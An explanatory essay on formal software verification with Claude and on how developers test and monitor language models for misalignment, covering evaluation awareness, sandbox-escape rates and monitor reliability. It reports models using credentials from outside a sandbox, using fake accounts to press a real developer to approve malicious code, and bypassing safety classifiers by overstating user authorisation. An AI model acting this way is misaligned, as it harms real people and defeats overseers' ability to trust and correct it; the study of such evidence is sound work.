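Mathematicians usually know which theorem they want to prove, while programmers rarely have a precise statement of what their software should do. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, writing the specification becomes the hard part. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude describe one of the company's software packages in Lean, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. The bugs were real, but finding them did not show that the rest of the code was correct.

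Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a way to get specifications without writing them from scratch. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tests many open-source libraries by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test implicitly requires that the program not crash on any input. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic turned these requirements into formal properties and had Claude prove them.

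The results cover 239 fuzz tests in 123 libraries. For each test, Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never cover them all. The proofs run to about 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Claude wrote them in a few weeks for Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

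While trying to prove that software could not crash, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Where Claude had to change a library, the proof applies only to the repaired version. Some targets remain unproved, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for them.

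All the proofs depend on a model of the computer that assumes a RISC-V processor, Linux, a fixed amount of memory, and a program that does one thing at a time and loads no outside code while running. The guarantee therefore does not cover errors that arise when several parts of a program run at once or when the hardware malfunctions. Most desktop computers and servers use other processors, so they run different compiled programs from the ones Claude proved safe. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof about a complete program for x86 processors, which are much more common and harder to model. Both projects make the trusted base smaller by proving properties of the compiled program, so a bug in the compiler can't invalidate the result.

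The largest limit is that the proof shows only that the software never crashes. An image decoder that never crashed but turned every photograph black would satisfy this property. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such faults, called logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules about how it should behave. Logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for, and a no-crash proof does not rule them out.

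For a few programs, Claude proved more. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. Nobody could prove that this description matches CPython, the standard version of the language, because CPython has no complete formal specification. As a cross-check, Anthropic ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters, and the results matched in 99.95% of cases. The roughly 850 mismatches involved differences the researchers already knew about.

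Here the proof shows that the interpreter matches its specification, and the cross-check tests whether that specification matches Python as people use it. The cross-check found no unexpected differences in 1.7 million random programs. By the same bound used for driverless miles, this shows with 95% confidence that such differences affect fewer than about one random program in 570,000. The rate could be higher for programs that people write, which may use features of Python that the random ones rarely did.

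## Large language models: safety tests without a proof

"Will not take harmful actions", the property people would most like to establish about Claude, is too imprecise to prove, unlike "never crashes", which Claude proved for 123 software libraries. Nobody has defined harm for every email, program or piece of advice a language model might produce, and there is no table of right answers like the one for collision avoidance. Developers instead run many tests of behaviour and argue from the results that the risk is small.

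### A risk rated "low"

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards against misuse. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. The worry is that a model with wide access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in ways that make serious harm more likely later, for example by altering the results of safety research.

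The "low" rating is a judgement, not a failure rate. Two months earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, had raised the rating from "very low" to "low" after models misbehaved in cybersecurity tests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) tentatively agrees with "low" for the new model, but calls such ratings "a function of vibes". Its reason is that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then has to decide whether it shows that a threshold has been crossed.

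The system cards for the two versions use much the same kinds of evidence. Some of it comes from outsiders, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

| Evidence | What it consists of | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural audit | Simulated conversations and tasks, scored by a judge model | The model behaves the same way in real use, and the judge notices bad behaviour |
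| Targeted tests | Situations that tempt the model to break a particular rule | The same, and real temptations are similar |
| Review of training | Records of the model cheating or playing to its grader | Bad tendencies would have appeared during training |
| Pilot and internal use | Monitored records of real work | The monitor notices problems, and later use is similar |
| Internal activity | Readings taken from inside the network | The readings capture what drives the behaviour |
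| Tests of evasive ability | Attempts at hidden side tasks | The model is trying its best |
| Earlier models | The record of previous Claude models | Similar training produces similar behaviour |

One of the targeted tests used a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) with deliberate gaps. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, an earlier model in the same line as Mythos 5.2.

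### Four arguments with one assumption in common

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which later system cards update, gives the reasoning behind the rating. It covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, and makes eight claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning dangerous tendencies that appear across many situations and that Anthropic has overlooked.

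Four arguments support this claim. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely", and so does the way the models were trained. Combining these into "very unlikely" is reasonable if the arguments could each be wrong for different reasons.

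*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the August report, explains why they might all be wrong together. Much of the reasoning has the form "we would have seen it, and we haven't". That reasoning depends on another of the eight claims, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on). If that claim is false, clean results from several sources are much weaker evidence.

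Some invented numbers illustrate how much this matters. Suppose each of the four kinds of evidence is four times as likely to look clean if the model is safe as if it is misaligned. If they are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 4⁴, or 256, and someone who started with a 10% suspicion that the model was misaligned would end with about 0.04%. Now suppose a misaligned model has a 5% chance of being able to hide from all four. Like any shared error, this limits the combined ratio, here to 20. The remaining suspicion then can't fall below about 0.55%, which is at least twelve times higher than if the evidence were independent.

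The assumption is also becoming harder to defend. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected, and took this as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) draw on AISI's tests of unreleased models to report that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

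The August report also argues that Anthropic would probably stop a harmful plan before it succeeded, because a misaligned model would probably try more than once, some attempts would happen where Anthropic is watching, and Anthropic would notice at least one. If a monitor catches each attempt with probability 0.3, independently, it catches at least one of ten attempts about 97% of the time. But if there is a 20% chance that the monitor can't detect that kind of attempt at all, the chance of catching at least one stays below 80%, however many attempts the model makes.

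Outside reviewers can share the developer's errors too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment part of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they worked solely from Anthropic's report and that the company could veto publication, though it redacted nothing. They expect different terms in future. Reviewers who see only the developer's report can find gaps in its reasoning, but they would have trouble finding errors in the underlying data.

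METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 directly, with some additional information from Anthropic, to evaluate how well the model can do AI research. The results bear on how much damage the model could do, but not on whether it would try.

### When a model suspects a test

The behavioural audit and the targeted tests both rely on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. This was hardly in doubt for most of the systems discussed so far. A collision avoidance network, for example, receives the same numbers from a simulator as from a real encounter and gives the same output. But a language model's input covers its whole situation, including details that may look staged, and the model can respond differently if it infers that the situation isn't real.

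UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, and the model may have behaved no differently. The figure would also be more informative alongside the rate in ordinary work. If the model considered the same possibility in 96% of real tasks, the tests would resemble use in this respect, and their results would carry over better. If the rate were 5%, nearly all the tests would have put the model in a state that is rare in use.

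Suppose the worst, that suspicion changes behaviour. Let s be the share of tests in which the model suspects a test, a its rate of harmful behaviour when it does, and b its rate when it doesn't. Then:

harm rate in tests = s × a + (1 − s) × b

If s is 0.96, only 40 of 1,000 tests give evidence about b, and the rest give evidence about a. If a tester sees no harm in any of the 1,000, the bound used for driverless miles puts b below 7.5% with 95% confidence. The naive calculation gives 0.3% because it counts all 1,000 tests as evidence about b. Lowering the bound on b to 0.3% would take about 25,000 tests with no harm.

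Even that figure is optimistic. The 4% of tests that raise no suspicion may be unusually simple, with little opportunity for harm, and the model may sometimes recognise a test without showing it. A safe model and a model that would misbehave only in real use would both pass a test they recognised. Passing such a test therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even a million more of them would give no evidence about which kind of model is being tested.

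### Better training or better recognition

Anthropic has also looked inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test. An investigator with tools for reading internal activity examines each transcript from the audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

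This is a different quantity from AISI's 96%. One is how often the model considers that it may be in a test, and the other is how often that possibility appears to affect a choice. But cheema complains that the system card doesn't make clear the direction or the size of the effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. A model that suspects a test might refuse a harmful request it would otherwise have accepted, or it might take a risk it would otherwise have avoided, because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

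The direction matters for the sandbox result, where newer models broke the rules far less often than Mythos 5. Better training could explain the fall from 39% to 3.1%. Better recognition of tests could also explain it, if the models' underlying tendency had not changed and they held back whenever they suspected a test. Recognition would then have to suppress about 92% of the violations, and AISI's 96% is high enough to allow that. If awareness affected only 43% of the scenarios, the rate would have fallen to about 22%, and training would have to account for the rest.

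These figures come from different tests, so the comparison is rough. Opus 5.5 provides another hint, because its sandbox result was almost the same as Mythos 5.2's although awareness influenced fewer of its choices. Improved training therefore seems likely to explain a good part of the change, but the published figures aren't enough to determine how much. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a similar disagreement over another experiment. Anthropic and AISI agree that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but disagree on whether the reason is training or awareness of being evaluated.

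### A test that affected real people

That experiment followed an incident during AISI's own testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time, and the safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

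Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation to find out why (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

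Here a model seems to have behaved worse because it believed it was in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against discounting bad behaviour in simulations on the grounds that the model thought nobody was at risk. The incident supports them, because the model was wrong about who was real, and a deployed model could make the same mistake.

When a model recognises a test, good behaviour may overstate how safe it is, and bad behaviour may understate it. These errors don't cancel out, and no one can correct for either without knowing how strongly the model's beliefs affect its behaviour. Bad behaviour is still more informative, because it proves that the model can act that way in at least one setting.

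### Records of real use

Records of a model's real work avoid the problem of staged situations. Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases where the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and were aimed at finishing the user's task. Anthropic found no deliberate underperformance, overtly malicious action or long-running deception.

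A rate below one in 10,000 could still mean almost 100 cases in a million completions, and it includes only the cases the monitor noticed. A monitor that is itself a language model may share blind spots with the model it watches, as models on judging panels do with each other. The rate also describes only one version of the model, used by one company's employees. As with driverless miles, the evidence has to be at least partly collected again for each new release.

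Searches of old test records can miss incidents. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached the real internet, and disclosed three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

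Finding all four known incidents is encouraging but weak evidence that the search catches most incidents. A method that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, so the result rules out little except much lower detection rates. The people who designed the wider search also knew what the four looked like. A better check would be to hide several hundred realistic, invented incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds, though the result would apply only to incidents like the invented ones.

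Another gap concerns the most serious harms. A model doing ordinary office work seldom controls a safety project that it could quietly ruin, so millions of uneventful completions provide little evidence of how it would act if it did.

### Looking inside the model

Examining a model's internal activity could help with both problems, since it doesn't rely only on what the model does or writes. The 43% figure, for example, came from readings of this activity. Trusting it means assuming that the tools pick up the right signal and miss nothing important, and that the judge interprets the result correctly. A reading labelled "awareness of a test" might instead track something broader, such as artificial-looking text.

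Researchers can get stronger evidence by intervening than by reading. They can suppress the internal signal that seems to represent awareness of a test, rerun the same situation, and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic has done this with Claude models and found more deceptive behaviour with the signal suppressed. This method comes close to measuring b, the rate of harm when the model doesn't suspect a test.

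This method assumes that suppressing the signal reduces the model's test awareness and has no other effect. Interfering with a network can also make its output confused or careless, which would raise the rate of bad behaviour for a different reason. Researchers can check for this by suppressing an unrelated signal just as strongly. If bad behaviour rises only when they suppress test awareness, it is more likely that test awareness was holding it down. If bad behaviour doesn't rise in either case, then either test awareness has no effect or the researchers suppressed the wrong signal.

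This evidence is valuable because it can fail for different reasons than the behavioural tests do. A model that behaves well in an audit, in monitored use and with test awareness suppressed has passed checks whose weaknesses only partly overlap. How much they overlap is unknown. Knight and Leveson could count joint failures because they knew the right answers, but nobody has a large set of secretly misaligned models on which to make a similar count. Researchers can train misaligned models on purpose and see which checks catch them, but those models may be easier to catch than models that became misaligned by accident.

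### The proposal for guaranteed safety

Some researchers think that this kind of evidence will never be good enough for very capable systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), proposed building AI systems that come with a quantitative guarantee. It has three components:

- A world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world.
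- A safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, and which other people can check.

The guarantee need not be absolute. It can be an upper limit on the probability of harm, and the world model can include uncertainty.

For a system that controls an electricity grid, the world model would contain the equations for power flow and a range of possible demand. The specification would set limits on voltage and frequency, and the verifier would try to prove that the system's commands keep the grid within those limits for every pattern of demand in the range. Bak and Tran did something similar with two aircraft, using a few equations of motion as the world model and a minimum distance between the aircraft as the specification.

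For an assistant that reads and sends email, the world model would have to describe how people react to messages, and the specification would have to define which reactions count as harm. A message that ends a business deal might be sabotage or good advice, and the specification would have to distinguish the two.

Andrew Dickson made this kind of objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, and applies to the world only as well as the symbols describe it. Dickson argued that the threats people fear most involve biology and human society, which are too complex to model accurately, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough either. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic raised a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. On this view, a proof moves the hard part of the problem into the world model and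 the specification.

A simple inequality shows how much this matters:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm, if the world model is right) + P(the world model is wrong)

A proof might reduce the first term to one in a billion, but if there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important, the limit on the total is still about 1%. Reducing that 1% would require comparing the model with measurements and looking for mistakes, so the guarantee would depend on the empirical evidence it was meant to replace.

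Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a world model needs only enough detail to determine whether the safety property in question holds, and can be deliberately cautious where knowledge is poor. In her account, the approach also doesn't require a specification of all human values. It can begin with AI systems that do limited jobs, and include monitoring that switches control to a simpler, safe system when events depart from the model.

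A more cautious world model is harder for a system to pass. If the grid's world model allowed demand to jump to any level at any moment, no controller could pass. The aircraft search had the same difficulty. Its proof covered only a narrow range of speeds, and there were collisions outside that range. For a grid, engineers can probably find a range of demand changes wide enough to be safe and narrow enough to be useful. But for the email assistant, a model that included everything a reader might do would rule out almost every message.

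Ammann's reply therefore works for limited jobs, but the critics are right about general assistants. Moving the difficulty to a world model still helps where it is possible, because engineers can read the model line by line, argue about its assumptions and compare its predictions with measurements, as forecasters do, which they can't do with a language model's weights.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

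The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began funding this approach in 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. The programme set out to develop mathematical languages for writing world models and specifications, use AI to help write the models and proofs, and test the results on practical problems in areas such as energy networks, telecommunications and clinical trials. Its central idea is a "gatekeeper", a system that lets another AI's plan go ahead only if it comes with an adequate guarantee.

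These are limited jobs of the kind Ammann describes. A verified controller for part of a power grid would be an achievement and would support the view that useful world models are possible, but it would provide hardly any evidence about what Mythos 5.2 does with a company's email.

AI progress has helped the verifier more than the world model or the specification. Language models can now write very long proofs about ordinary software, which greatly reduces the verifier's work. They can also draft world models and specifications, but a person still has to decide whether the world model describes the right world and the specification forbids the right things.

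### Dividing the claim

"Will not take harmful actions" combines many smaller claims, and the best available evidence differs from one to another:

| Part of the claim | Best evidence available |
|---|---|
| The model can't send data out of its sandbox | Proof about the surrounding software, given its settings and hardware |
| The model can't make a payment without a person's approval | Proof about the payment software |
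| A program it writes meets a stated requirement | Proof about that program |
| It rarely uses credentials it has no permission to use | Tests and monitored use |
| It rarely helps people with dangerous requests | Tests and monitored use |
| It would not quietly weaken safety research | Partial tests only; no agreed measure |
| It has no harmful aims that nobody has noticed | No agreed measure |

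The provable parts all concern either the ordinary software around the model or something the model has produced. They hold whatever the model is like inside, for the same reason that a shield makes the toy network safe. They are also less complete than they look, because a proof that the payment software requires approval doesn't cover a model that persuades someone to approve.

The four incidents from Anthropic's search are a useful test of this division. The company that built the tests had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it real access. The property "no data leaves this network" is precise enough to verify, and checking the actual configuration would have prevented the incidents without any knowledge of Claude's intentions. A proof about the sandbox program that assumed the settings were correct would have missed the fault.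 In AISI's case the connection was deliberate, so there was no isolation to prove, and only the model's behaviour could have prevented harm.

For the middle rows of the table, testers can estimate a failure rate once they define what counts as a failure and which situations to include. Tests can then support a claim that the model fails less than once in N situations, though it may behave differently in use. Nobody is close to a proof about the network's weights, because there is no formal definition of a dangerous request, and a definition simple enough to use in a proof would probably miss many dangerous requests.

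There is no formal definition yet of what it means for a model to weaken safety research. When a model overlooks a flaw in an experiment, it may have made an honest mistake, and nobody may know the right answer. Researchers can measure part of the claim by giving the model problems with known solutions and comparing its work on safety topics with its work on equally difficult problems in other areas. Consistently worse work on safety topics would be a warning sign. Similar results would be less reassuring if the model could tell which problems had known solutions.
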